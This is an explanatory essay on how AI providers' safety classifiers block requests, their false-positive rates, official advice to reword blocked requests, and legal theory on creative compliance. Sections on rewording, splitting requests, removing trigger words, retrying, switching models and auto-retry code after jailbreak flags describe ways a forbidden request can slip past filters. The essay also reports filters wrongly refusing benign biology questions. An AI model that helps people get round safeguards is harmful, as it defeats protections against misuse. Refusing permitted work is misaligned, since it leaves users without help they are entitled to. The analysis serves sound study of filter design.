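# Official advice to reword blocked AI requests, and whether it weakens safety filters

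## How safety filters work and why they block legitimate requests

Companies that offer AI chatbots use safety filters, which are automated classifiers, separate from the main model, that score a request or an answer and can block it. After a block, the user often sees an error message or a help page that advises rewording the request. That may be all a student with an ordinary biology question needs, but someone with a forbidden request can follow the same advice and may learn what the filter does not catch.

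How much rewording helps either of them depends on why the filter blocked the request. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has described its filters in some detail, including their errors, so most of what follows is about them.

### From request to answer

In the simplest arrangement, an input filter scores the request first. If the score is below a set threshold, the main model starts to answer, and an output filter scores the answer as the model writes it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company has replaced its separate input and output filters with one that reads the answer alongside the request, because some answers look harmless on their own but harmful when read with the request.

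The newer system also screens exchanges in two stages. First, a probe that requires little computing power checks every exchange by reading the numerical states inside the main model as it processes text. A larger, slower classifier then checks whatever the probe flags. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some extra computing time but does not necessarily block the user's answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released to the general public on 9 June 2026, describes the same two stages for that model's cybersecurity filter.

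A filter can block an answer before it begins or partway through. In the second case, Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text. The text that triggers the filter may also come from something other than the user's message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, uploaded files and web search results. Someone who uploads a paper on viruses and asks for a summary may reword the question several times without changing the text that triggered the filter.

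The main model can also decline a request itself, because its developers trained it to turn some requests down. A filter is separate from the model and can block an answer that the model was ready to give. The two kinds of refusal are easy to confuse. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) point out in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both reach a developer's software under the label "refusal", with an extra field for the category when a filter was responsible.

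Anthropic tested harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, declined 0.03% of them without the deployment filters. Fable 5 declined 0.01% through the API with its filters running. The second figure is a poor guide to how often the filters block people, because Anthropic ran the test with fallback switched on. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, and a prompt that model answered presumably did not count as declined.

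### Policy, detection and intent

A usage policy is the provider's written rules for what users may and may not do. The filter enforces these rules imperfectly and without direct access to the user's intent. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) treats policy writing, model training and real-time classifiers as separate layers of work, but users tend to see their combined result as a single message.

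*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test of the launch version, includes a multiple-choice exam question about giraffes and natural selection. The filter blocked the question, and the error message stated that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". The policy cannot sensibly be read as forbidding school questions about evolution. The message described a detection by the filter as an apparent violation, so a user who believed it would misunderstand what the policy permits.

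Filters can also miss requests that the policy forbids. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A filter may detect nothing unusual in such a request, despite the bad intent behind it.

Dual-use requests are harder still, since the answer could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner could send identical requests, and it would be impossible to tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic therefore intends to serve professional biologists through verified access, a programme that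 loosens some filters for people whose identity and work the company has checked.

### Two errors and one threshold

A false positive is a permitted request that the filter blocks, and a miss is a forbidden request that it lets through. If the filter blocks every request whose score *s* is at or above a threshold *t*, the false-positive rate is the share of permitted requests with *s* ≥ *t*, and the miss rate is the share of forbidden requests with *s* < *t*. Some permitted requests score higher than some forbidden ones, so no value of *t* separates the two groups. Lowering *t* blocks more forbidden requests but also more permitted ones, and raising it lets more of both through.

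Even a low rate of wrongful refusals affects many people, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Anthropic reports that the first version of its classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, and that the later system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 0.05%, a million harmless queries produce 500 wrongful blocks. If the same traffic also included 100 forbidden requests (an invented number) and the filter caught them all, five in six blocked requests would still be harmless.

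Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a provider needs a filter that better separates the two groups of scores, which requires better training data or a better classifier.

### The biology filter for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used both remedies for biology in 2026. Its earlier models had filters that blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company decided this was no longer enough for Fable 5, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups and partly because the model had become much better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though they had no training for the task. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

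Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and redirected to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic says the over-blocking was deliberate. The filter blocked harmful and dual-use material, plus a safety margin of adjacent content that was very likely benign. The company expected many false positives and accepted them, reasoning that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

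Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into competing systems. The rate for an individual user could be very different, since a biology teacher might see a block in every session while a programmer might never see one.

The anonymous test bears this out. Its 120 questions came from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects:

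| Subject | Blocked by the Fable 5 filter |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the filter treated school biology more harshly than virology, and the test captured one configuration at one moment. But the gap between 15 out of 15 and 0 out of 45 is too wide to be chance. Professional testers saw the same concentration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions, and that another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

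On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a revised filter. The company trains these classifiers from what it calls a constitution, a written list of rules about what to allow and block. Its staff rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now expect answers about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and clinicians more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked as dual-use subjects, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

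The 85% drop counts all biology fallbacks in the test, including blocks that Anthropic wanted. If the new filter still stops everything the old one was right to stop, at least 85% of those fallbacks were triggered by harmless requests. It is uncertain whether the new filter does so. Anthropic checked that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content but gave no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

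Anthropic has used the term "false positive" in two senses. In the August announcement, it applied the term to very low-risk requests that fall inside the safety margin. In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and wrote in the same passage that its cybersecurity filter would go on blocking some benign uses out of caution. By the second definition, a harmless request inside a deliberate margin is not a false positive. Anthropic lists biology among the categories with low volumes of false positives as of September 2026, and that claim may be accurate even if the filter blocks many harmless requests from toxicologists.

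### Why harmless wording can cause a refusal

A deliberate margin explains why a filter blocks whole subjects, but not why only one of two equally innocent requests gets an answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace that difference to what a model learns from its training examples. They studied refusals trained into small open models, with no separate filter. Filters also learn from examples of what to block, so a similar mechanism is plausible, but the study's percentages do not apply to filters.

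Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful queries paired with refusals. For example, a query might ask how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Only the break-in and the theft are harmful, but the model also learns to associate the harmless parts of the query with refusal, including the cabinet, the office, the documents and the phrase "explain the steps". Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

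To test the idea, they had the language model GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training query and checked that it would answer the cleaned version. GPT-4o then rewrote each cleaned query at three levels of distance from the original. At Level 1, it kept every object and action and changed only the wording. At Level 2, it could drop one element. At Level 3, it could drop any number, so the filing-cabinet query became a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

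The researchers trained the models on a weighted sum of two losses,

*L* = *α* · (loss on harmful queries) + (1 − *α*) · (loss on harmless queries),

where the first term rewards refusing and the second rewards answering. At *α* = 1 the models saw nothing but refusals, and one of them, a version of Llama 3 with its original refusals removed, went on to refuse 100% of the harmless triggers. The table gives refusal rates, in per cent, for the milder setting of *α* = 0.2. The Llama 2 model went through a slightly different training method.

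| Harmless query | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.63 | 71.37 | 22.18 | 66.94 |
| Level 1 (new words, same content) | 3.23 | 70.56 | 16.63 | 66.13 |
| Level 2 (one element may go) | 3.21 | 64.26 | 14.86 | 62.25 |
| Level 3 (any elements may go) | 2.01 | 45.38 | 3.21 | 31.73 |

Level 1 is a surface edit that changes the wording but asks for the same thing and adds no information. After training, it lowered refusals by less than one percentage point in both models, or about two queries in a set of roughly 250. Level 3 made a real difference, but the person who wanted to know about the filing cabinet now gets an answer to a vaguer question. The paper's example of Level 2 drops the word "legally", which if anything makes the request look less innocent, yet refusals at that level fell on average. Resemblance to the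 training examples seems to have mattered more than how harmless the request sounded. Every query in this experiment was harmless, so the results apply only to false positives and don't measure how the same edits would affect refusals of forbidden requests.

The models' internal representations support the same reading. Xue and colleagues compared the model's representation of each query from Koala, a collection of ordinary chatbot questions, with those of the triggers. The queries the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

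As a remedy, the researchers used the cleaned queries as training examples of what to answer. When 248 of these replaced about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the Llama 3 model's refusals fell from 57.22% to 21.11% on Koala and from 95.75% to 0.99% on grade-school mathematics problems. The share of harmful requests that got through on one benchmark rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. When the researchers built the harmless examples from Level 3 rewrites instead, that share was only 4.23%, but refusals on Koala rose to 60.34%. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases of apology, a crude method that is nonetheless unlikely to account for changes that large. Anthropic revised the biology filter in a similar way, using detailed rules for benign uses close to the boundary and new training data to match.

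## What official guidance tells blocked users to do

Blocked users often cannot tell whether the block was a false positive, and much of the advice from providers is the same either way. Error messages contain the shortest version, help pages go into more detail, and people answering questions on support forums add their own suggestions. The advice comes in six kinds: add true context, narrow the task, remove the surface features that triggered the filter, retry unchanged, switch to another model, and appeal or apply for access. These differ in how much new information they give the provider.

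### The bare advice to reword

By 2024, OpenAI was telling users of its image generator, DALL-E 3, that a blocked request might succeed if they reworded it. In the forum thread *Worried about being banned*, a developer quoted an error message telling users who believed a rejection was a mistake that "your request may succeed if retried, or by adjusting your prompt". The developer's rejected request was for a story illustration of two ships on a stormy sea. An OpenAI model had written the prompt, and OpenAI's separate moderation tool had found nothing wrong with it.

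Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, where it runs its own filters. Gavranović (2025), in *Azure OpenAI API*, reported that a filter blocked a request to a scheduling assistant. The user had asked for automatic daily reports, turned them off, then asked for them again on the tenth of each month. At the third request, the filter flagged a suspected jailbreak, meaning an attempt to defeat the safeguards. It rated the same text safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Microsoft's error message included "Please modify your prompt and retry".

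That did no harm here, because the request was innocent. But the sentence isn't specific to any reason for the block, so someone attacking the safeguards would presumably get the same invitation. Microsoft also says in its documentation that the error response identifies the category that triggered the filter, so an attacker would know which detector had caught the attempt.

Google's messages are similar. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer posting as mkcoder had asked Google's image generator for a close-up of a man with short brown hair and a suit. The error message said "Try rephrasing the prompt" and invited feedback from anyone who thought the block was a mistake. In *Need assistance*, a user posting as LetsPlay quoted a message from Google's video generator, Veo, which said the prompt contained "sensitive words" that violated Google's rules on responsible AI. The user could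 either rephrase the prompt or ask a Google representative for allowlisting, which exempts a customer from a restriction. Both posts are undated. A user who took the Veo message literally would conclude that the same request complies with the rules if it is worded differently.

In spring 2026, OpenAI was still giving blocked users the unqualified advice to rephrase. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published on 7 May 2026, reproduces a notice that a chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk. The notice included the advice "If this seems wrong, try rephrasing your request", followed by an invitation to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's verified access programme for security work. The advice was odd here because the blocked request was for a working attack on a published software flaw. In the same post, OpenAI showed the model fulfilling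 that request for an approved user and presented refusal as the default for everyone else. Rephrasing was not supposed to work, and a security professional who needed the attack for testing should have applied for access straight away.

Anthropic's current pages are no more specific about what to change. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and the equivalent page for the Fable models contain the same sentence: "Editing your previous message before retrying often helps." The advice is recent, since both pages refer to false-positive rates as of September 2026 and cover Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

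The advice applies after a fallback, when the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. The filter may then block the conversation again because the original request is still there. Editing that request changes what the filter reads. Anthropic does not explain which edits help or what it means by "often". Correcting a misleading phrase, dropping an unimportant question, or replacing a single word would all count as following the advice.

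### OpenAI's change of wording

OpenAI became more careful within weeks of its May post. It published a help article in June 2026 for the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, and a later version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, was online at the end of July. Both versions include the sentence "Changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed", which none of the messages above contain. OpenAI also says that rewording a request does not guarantee a response. It tells users to check the request against the usage policies first and try again only if the policies allow it.

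This separates whether a request is allowed from whether a filter flags it, which the Veo message treats as the same thing. OpenAI's article also says that a notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation, so it avoids the mistake in the Fable 5 message about the giraffe question. The user still has to judge whether the request is allowed, and a user with bad intentions can skip that step.

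Some of OpenAI's other texts don't mention rewording. In the 2026 forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher quoted a block message whose only advice was that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?*, a general help page, directs users to the policies and customer support. OpenAI's advice therefore differs between products, but its 2026 texts on biology and cybersecurity are clearer than the old image error about what rewording can achieve.

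### Adding true context

*Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, an undated Anthropic page about an older model, contains the company's plainest advice to add information to a request. The filters are meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The page suggests that blocked users try rephrasing the question or "providing additional context about your legitimate use case". If a message has to include encoded text, which can look like an attempt to hide something, the page advises users to explain how and why the text is used.

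Anthropic gives developers different advice on the last point. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* suggests that they consider whether the encoded text is essential. Leaving it out gives the filter less information, whereas adding an explanation gives it more.

OpenAI's help article also leans towards less context, recommending "only the context needed to explain the outcome you want". People who use both companies' products may find the advice contradictory, though each company could be right about its own filter. Background information can help a classifier recognise ordinary work, but it can also add more words that the classifier associates with harm.

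The same suggestion appears on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that passes users' requests to models from several companies. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a thread from 2026, someone who used "we" for Cursor replied that explaining the goal and context clearly sometimes helps, especially in a project close to security or login credentials. In the forum's main thread on these blocks, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, someone gave a very similar answer, and a user thanked them, calling them Dean. The replies appear to come from Cursor staff, who know what has worked for customers, but Cursor only relays Anthropic's decisions and cannot change them.

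One user in the main thread, which began in April 2026, reported getting past a block by explaining the project. The user was working on tools for auditing an AI system that analysed surveillance footage, and the blocked message was just "Go ahead.", approving a plan the model had proposed. The user wrote a short paragraph about why the audit mattered, and the work continued. Another participant replied that the blocked prompts were so innocuous that there was nothing to clarify. A third had seen the filter block "hello!" during work on a scheduler for an assembly line. Users also described blocks that came and went on the same simple tasks, so the audit work might have continued without the explanation.

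Adding context to a blocked request clarifies it when the context is true and the task is permitted. The provider learns the purpose of the work, where it takes place, or who authorised it, which can matter a great deal for a dual-use request. But the filter cannot verify these details.

### Asking for less

In its June and July articles, OpenAI mainly advises users to narrow their requests. For cybersecurity, it recommends focusing on a defensive outcome, such as finding, preventing or fixing a security problem, and leaving out exploit details that this outcome does not require. For biology, it recommends focusing on safety, prevention, analysis or reducing risk, and leaving out unnecessary procedural detail.

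A user who actually asks for less has sent a different request. For example, an administrator who wants to know whether a server is vulnerable may not need a working attack on it. If the administrator asks only whether the server is vulnerable, the provider can answer without supplying the riskier material.

However, a user can also follow the advice by describing the original task more vaguely, or by calling it defensive, while still hoping for the original answer. This surface edit gives the provider less information about the task without changing the answer the user wants. OpenAI's advice covers changes to both the outcome the user wants and the details the user mentions, without distinguishing between them.

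Anthropic is much more exact about one type of block, which it calls reasoning extraction. Its models reason internally before they answer, and a filter blocks requests to reproduce that reasoning in the answer. On the Opus page, Anthropic lists these blocks under distillation, which means training one model on another's output. It recommends no fallback model for them, so it advises developers to "change the prompt rather than retry the request".

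According to Anthropic's developer page, the cause of the block is often a template with a section for the model to fill in with its thoughts. The template may be in a system prompt or tool description, where the person typing never sees it. The page lists permitted alternatives: a short explanation, the evidence behind a result, a summary of the actions taken, or the summarised reasoning that the API supplies separately. If the filter blocks the new version too, the developer should contact support and give the request ID. Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code, its programming tool, also suggests that users switch off their customisations and resend the same prompt to find out whether one of them caused the block.

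A developer who takes this advice accepts a permitted substitute for the forbidden output. The provider learns that the developer did not need the verbatim reasoning, and the new request complies with the policy as well as passing the filter. Anthropic can be this precise because the forbidden output is easy to describe. A similar list of safe substitutes for virology or penetration testing would be far harder to write, and a detailed description of what is and isn't allowed could itself help an attacker.

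In July 2026 a Cursor user asked for a file of common English words, and Anthropic's filter blocked the request. The reply in *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy* called the block a false positive and suggested, among other things, splitting the prompt into smaller parts. That is sensible for a word list. But a split request still covers everything the original did, even though each part is smaller and the change can look like narrowing. It also gives the provider no information about why the user wants the material.

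### Removing surface triggers

The two Sonnet 4.5 pages also list patterns that cause false positives, such as encoded strings (including the harmless codes programmers use to identify software versions) and long system prompts with intricate conditions. Anthropic says both can resemble jailbreak attempts or efforts to disguise a request. It also advises developers whose applications do not specifically need biological or chemical information to consider rephrasing requests to avoid those subjects.

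Because the biology advice is conditional, it helps only where biology can be replaced without losing anything, as in an application that uses it as filler in sample data. It doesn't help a biology teacher. Anthropic has not carried the list over to its Fable and Opus pages, which describe the subjects its filters block.

Rewording a request to remove a trigger, without changing the task, gives the provider no new information. It can help only if the filter was reacting to the wording rather than the task. In Xue and colleagues' experiment with trained refusals, changing only the wording made almost no difference.

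Advice on forums goes further than the official pages. The accepted answer to Gavranović came from an account labelled "Microsoft External Staff Moderator", which makes it more official than an ordinary user's reply but less official than Microsoft's own documentation. The writer sensibly recommended checking everything the application sent to the model, because earlier messages or hidden instructions could have caused the block. The answer also included sample code to delete certain words from earlier messages and retry automatically after a jailbreak flag. That code treats every flag as a mistake, so it would handle a real jailbreak attempt the same way as the request for monthly reports.

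The replies in both Google threads read like support desk messages. Both begin by welcoming the user to the Google Cloud Community, and one offers more help if the user replies within two business days, but neither identifies its author as a Google employee. The reply to mkcoder recommended simpler, more neutral wording and suggested removing the man's name in case the model connected it with a real person. It also mentioned relaxing the safety setting, a control that Google gives to developers. The reply to LetsPlay said more bluntly that even minor changes in wording "can sometimes help bypass the filter". LetsPlay wanted help with what they called a simple video, but "bypass" is still an accurate word for getting a request past the filter by changing only its wording, whether or not the filter was right to block it.

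In the DALL-E thread, users had already begun to work out what the filter reacted to. One had found the responsible word by trial and error and recommended keeping a list of words to avoid. Another traced a series of rejections to the name of an ancient goddess, which is also the name of a terrorist group. None of the people giving this advice identified themselves as OpenAI staff. They wanted legitimate pictures, but what they learned about the filter would have been just as useful to someone seeking illegitimate ones.

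### Retrying unchanged and switching models

Some of the advice involves no rewording. OpenAI's image error suggested retrying or adjusting the prompt, and Cursor's July reply described the block on the word list as "often transient". Claude Code automatically resends a request once before showing an error if an output filter stops the response before the model has finished its reasoning or begun any text.

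An unchanged retry can succeed because the model usually writes a different answer each time, so the output filter checks different text. DALL-E 3's results also varied because a language model rewrote the user's prompt before the image generator received it. The provider learns only that the user tried again, although OpenAI counts frequent risky-looking requests towards temporary checks on the whole account.

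Retrying is much less useful when the filter reads the entire conversation. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that a new message in the same session will usually produce the same refusal, even if they close the program and resume the session later. It tells them to go back to a point before the turn that triggered the block, "then rephrase or take a different approach". If they can't identify that turn, it tells them to start a fresh conversation. Starting fresh removes a phrase that happened to trigger the filter, but it also removes earlier messages that might have shown what the work was for.

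Blocked users can sometimes send the same request to another model. Those blocked on Sonnet 4.5 could continue with Claude Sonnet 4, which had different safety measures. Anthropic suggested that developers automate the switch and log each incident to look for patterns in the false positives. On the Fable models, biology, chemistry and life-sciences requests currently go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Users can turn automatic switching off and then either edit the message and retry on the same model or send it unchanged to a less capable one.

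OpenAI offered a similar option in its June article. When an additional safety check slowed a response, the user could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that did not use those checks. OpenAI said that changing models "does not bypass OpenAI's Usage Policies or other safeguards". The July version no longer mentions the option.

Switching to another model from the same company gives the provider no new facts about the user or the task. The provider is willing to answer because the other model is less capable or has different safeguards, not because the request looks safer. If the user instead follows Cursor's advice to try a model from another company, Anthropic sees no further requests, and the new provider receives the request without knowing that Anthropic's filter blocked it.

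### Reporting a mistake or applying for access

An appeal gives the provider information that no filter could get from the request. OpenAI asks people to contact support when its systems repeatedly block a clearly benign or authorised request. It asks them to include the exact message, the model and product, the time, the request's identification number if available, and a brief description of the task with sensitive details removed. The provider can then find the block in its records and compare it with the user's explanation. Anthropic's "Send feedback" button and OpenAI's thumbs-down control are quicker to use but provide less detail. Both companies say this feedback helps them improve the filters.

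Reporting a block may do little for the person who reports it. In its June article, OpenAI noted that feedback does not immediately remove the account-level checks. OpenAI handles lost access separately. On *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer page in use in November 2026, it directs customers to support if it has wrongly limited their access and they need it back before a seven-day period ends.

An application for verified access covers the applicant and their work as a whole. OpenAI may ask applicants to Trusted Access for Cyber about their organisation and its security capabilities, the defensive work they want to do, and the account they will use, and for evidence of their identity or trustworthiness. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. It suggests the first to people whose security work its filters block, such as those running authorised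 penetration tests, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems. The provider can check these details and can turn the applicant down.

A University of Chicago team analysed the public policies of 14 popular generative AI tools and found that few explained how users could report a problem or appeal a moderation decision. By contrast, advice to rephrase is often in the error message itself, and following it takes a few seconds.

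### Which revisions look alike

The table classifies revisions by two criteria. A revision is legitimate if the usage policy permits the request, and what the provider can learn from it depends on whether it adds information or only rewords the request. The table groups retrying unchanged and switching models with rewording because they add no information either.

| | Informs the provider | Only rewords, or changes nothing |
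|---|---|---|
| Permitted request | True context; a narrower task; an appeal or application with accurate details | Surface triggers removed; the same request retried or sent to another model |
| Forbidden request | A narrower task that drops the forbidden part; context, appeals or applications that are honest (and confirm the block) or invented (and only appear to inform) | Surface triggers removed; the same request retried or sent to another model |

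The two cells on the right contain the same steps. Rewording that gets a request through corrects a false positive if the request is permitted and produces a miss if it is forbidden. The miss is learned circumvention if the user relied on what earlier blocks or advice had revealed. Learned circumvention resembles what legal scholars call creative compliance, meeting the wording of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose.

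The cases in the left-hand cells are almost as hard to tell apart. An administrator testing her own company's server and an intruder who claims to be doing the same can write identical explanations. Comparing the blocked text with the revised text may show whether the user added anything, but not whether the addition is true. The provider can check that better through an appeal or application, because it can look for evidence outside the conversation.

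"Try rephrasing" and "edit your message" apply to all four cells. OpenAI's instruction to retry only if the request is allowed is meant for the top row, but users decide for themselves whether it applies. Anthropic's advice on reasoning extraction is more specific, because it names both the forbidden output and some permitted substitutes. A developer in the bottom row who accepts a substitute moves to the top row. Users with other forbidden requests can also move there by genuinely narrowing what they ask for, but not by splitting a request into parts, since they still end up asking for all of it.

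## Creative compliance, rules and standards

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators to describe four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, and others complain but pay. Some break the law by inventing expenses or taking undeclared cash abroad. People with enough money or expertise can also practise what McBarnet calls creative compliance. Their lawyers change the legal form of their affairs so that an unfavourable law no longer applies, or a favourable one does.

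### The orphan subsidiary

One of her main examples comes from British company accounts in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' profits, losses, assets and debts in its accounts. The purpose was to show everything the parent controlled, so that it could not hide a failing business or a large debt in a separate company. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board of directors.

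Advisers found a way around both tests. B issued two kinds of shares in equal amounts. A took one kind and its bank took the other, so A owned exactly half of B. A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, so A did not control the composition of the board. But each of A's directors had two votes, while each of the bank's had one. On a board of four, A would have four of the six votes and could win every decision. The definition covered who appointed the directors but not how many votes each had.

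A could now use B for risky ventures or heavy borrowing. As an invented example, suppose the rest of A's group made a profit of £10 million and B lost £4 million. The group's accounts would show a profit of £6 million with B included and £10 million without it. The better figures could raise the share price, the managers' performance pay and the amount the group could borrow. McBarnet reports that household-name companies routinely used devices of this kind, and that this one became known as the orphan subsidiary.

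A did not have to lie about its shares or its directors, so the arrangement was not evasion. It could produce a lawyer's opinion that B fell outside the definition. McBarnet stresses that this is only a claim to legality, because nobody knows whether such an arrangement is lawful until a court rules on it. Many succeed because no one contests them. But even a company that loses in court has argued about the law instead of ignoring it, which protects it from the penalties and disgrace of fraud. She adds that the distinction is not always clear, since some aggressive tax schemes do become fraud.

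### Why redrafting was not enough

Parliament widened the definition of a subsidiary in 1989. Company B now counted as a subsidiary of company A if A had a "participating interest" in it and actually dominated it. Legislators refused to define these terms more precisely because they wanted to give advisers less to exploit. Companies responded with the deadlocked joint venture, in which two companies each owned half of a third. Each claimed that neither controlled it, and both left it out of their accounts.

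Something similar happened with national insurance, a British charge on wages that employers and employees both pay. It did not apply to shares, so financial firms began paying large bonuses in shares, which staff could sell immediately. The government then extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms switched to fine wine, which was just as easy to sell but was not traded on one.

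McBarnet concludes that even sweeping changes in the law are unlikely to end creative compliance by themselves. Part of the cause is the law itself, because legislators cannot foresee everything and any wording is open to argument. The rest is the attitude of people who treat the law as "a material to be worked on" and will treat new wording the same way. She therefore argues that taxpayers and their advisers need to judge compliance by the policy behind the words, but admits that this is hard to achieve.

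The successive devices show that redrafting failed, but she has no comparable case in which a change of attitude succeeded. She has only a British tax official's remark that appeals to good citizenship had worked in the Netherlands.

Advice about blocked requests could encourage either attitude. Google's message about "sensitive words" invites users to change their wording, while OpenAI's 2026 help article refers them to the policy. Neither message is likely to matter to someone determined to get a forbidden answer, but they could influence people who have not yet thought about the difference between rewording a request and following the policy.

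### Rules, standards and the filter

The orphan subsidiary depended on a precise definition. Lawmakers can instead write a standard, which is a general test. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas what a standard requires is decided afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive safely is a standard because a police officer or a court has to decide later whether the driving was safe.

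Rules generally take more work to write than standards, because someone must decide the answers in advance, but less work to apply, because standards need a fresh judgement in each case. Rules therefore tend to suit conduct that occurs very often. They also make it easier for people to find out what is allowed before they act. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, since a rule's content can be fixed in advance whether the rule is short or extremely complicated.

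Any rule will fit some cases badly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as generalisations that people keep following even where they produce the wrong result. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible people off the road, but it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. A "No dogs allowed" rule in a restaurant excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear or a pig.

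The manager could decide by the rule's purpose instead of its wording, admitting the guide dog and refusing the pig. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making, in which a rule is only a rule of thumb. In practice there are many positions between always following a rule and treating it as a rough guide. The more readily the manager departs from the rule, the better each decision can serve the rule's purpose, but the less the rule limits the manager.

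Parts of a safety filter look like a standard. Anthropic's constitution is written in ordinary language, and a classifier trained on examples can use context that a list of banned words would miss.

The finished filter, however, is a rule by Kaplow's test of timing. The provider has trained the classifier and set the threshold before the request arrives. Unless the user appeals, nobody asks afterwards whether blocking the request served the filter's purpose. A person applying a general standard about biological weapons would surely have allowed the exam question about giraffes. The filter has a fixed boundary, as a speed limit does, but it is so much more complicated that its decisions are easy to mistake for case-by-case judgement. A provider with millions of requests to screen could hardly make a considered judgement on each.

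The filter produces false positives when it covers too much and misses when it covers too little. The usage policy is a generalisation about what causes harm, and the filter is a second generalisation that approximates the policy. When the filter blocks a school biology question by accident, the error is only in the filter. A toxicologist whose harmless work falls inside Anthropic's deliberate safety margin is more like the responsible fifteen-year-old, whom lawmakers knowingly exclude.

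People outside the company cannot read this boundary as a tax lawyer reads a statute, but they can probe it by submitting requests. Each result shows which side of the boundary one piece of text fell on, and it arrives in seconds, whereas the designer of a tax scheme may wait years for a court to rule on it.

Court decisions under a standard also teach people where the limits are. But a judge who saw ten versions of the same scheme would notice their shared aim, whereas a filter that scores each request separately has no record of the other nine. Providers can limit the problem by examining whole conversations or accounts, and by retraining the filter so that past results are a poor guide to what it will block.

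### When officials publish their test

A provider could reduce the guesswork by explaining what triggers its filter. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, draws a distinction that helps in thinking about the consequences. Conduct rules set out how the public should behave, and decision rules set out how officials should treat people who have behaved in a certain way. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose examples were "Let no man steal", addressed to everyone, and an instruction to the judge to hang convicted thieves.

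Dan-Cohen imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, so that lawmakers can send a different message to each. He applies this to duress, the defence for people who commit a crime because of a threat. Lawmakers may want the public to believe that the crime is forbidden whatever the pressure, but also want judges to spare people who gave in to pressure that anyone might have yielded to. Soundproof rooms would allow both. In the real world, people hear about the defence, and it may weaken their resolve to obey the law. Dan-Cohen calls this a side effect of the decision rule on conduct. He thinks actual legal systems partly separate the two audiences, because some messages reach officials more reliably than they reach the public, though he describes this practice without endorsing it.

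A usage policy is a conduct rule in this sense, and the filter's boundary serves as a decision rule, although software applies it. Providers publish the policy but keep the threshold and most of the training examples private, so the two rules are fairly well separated.

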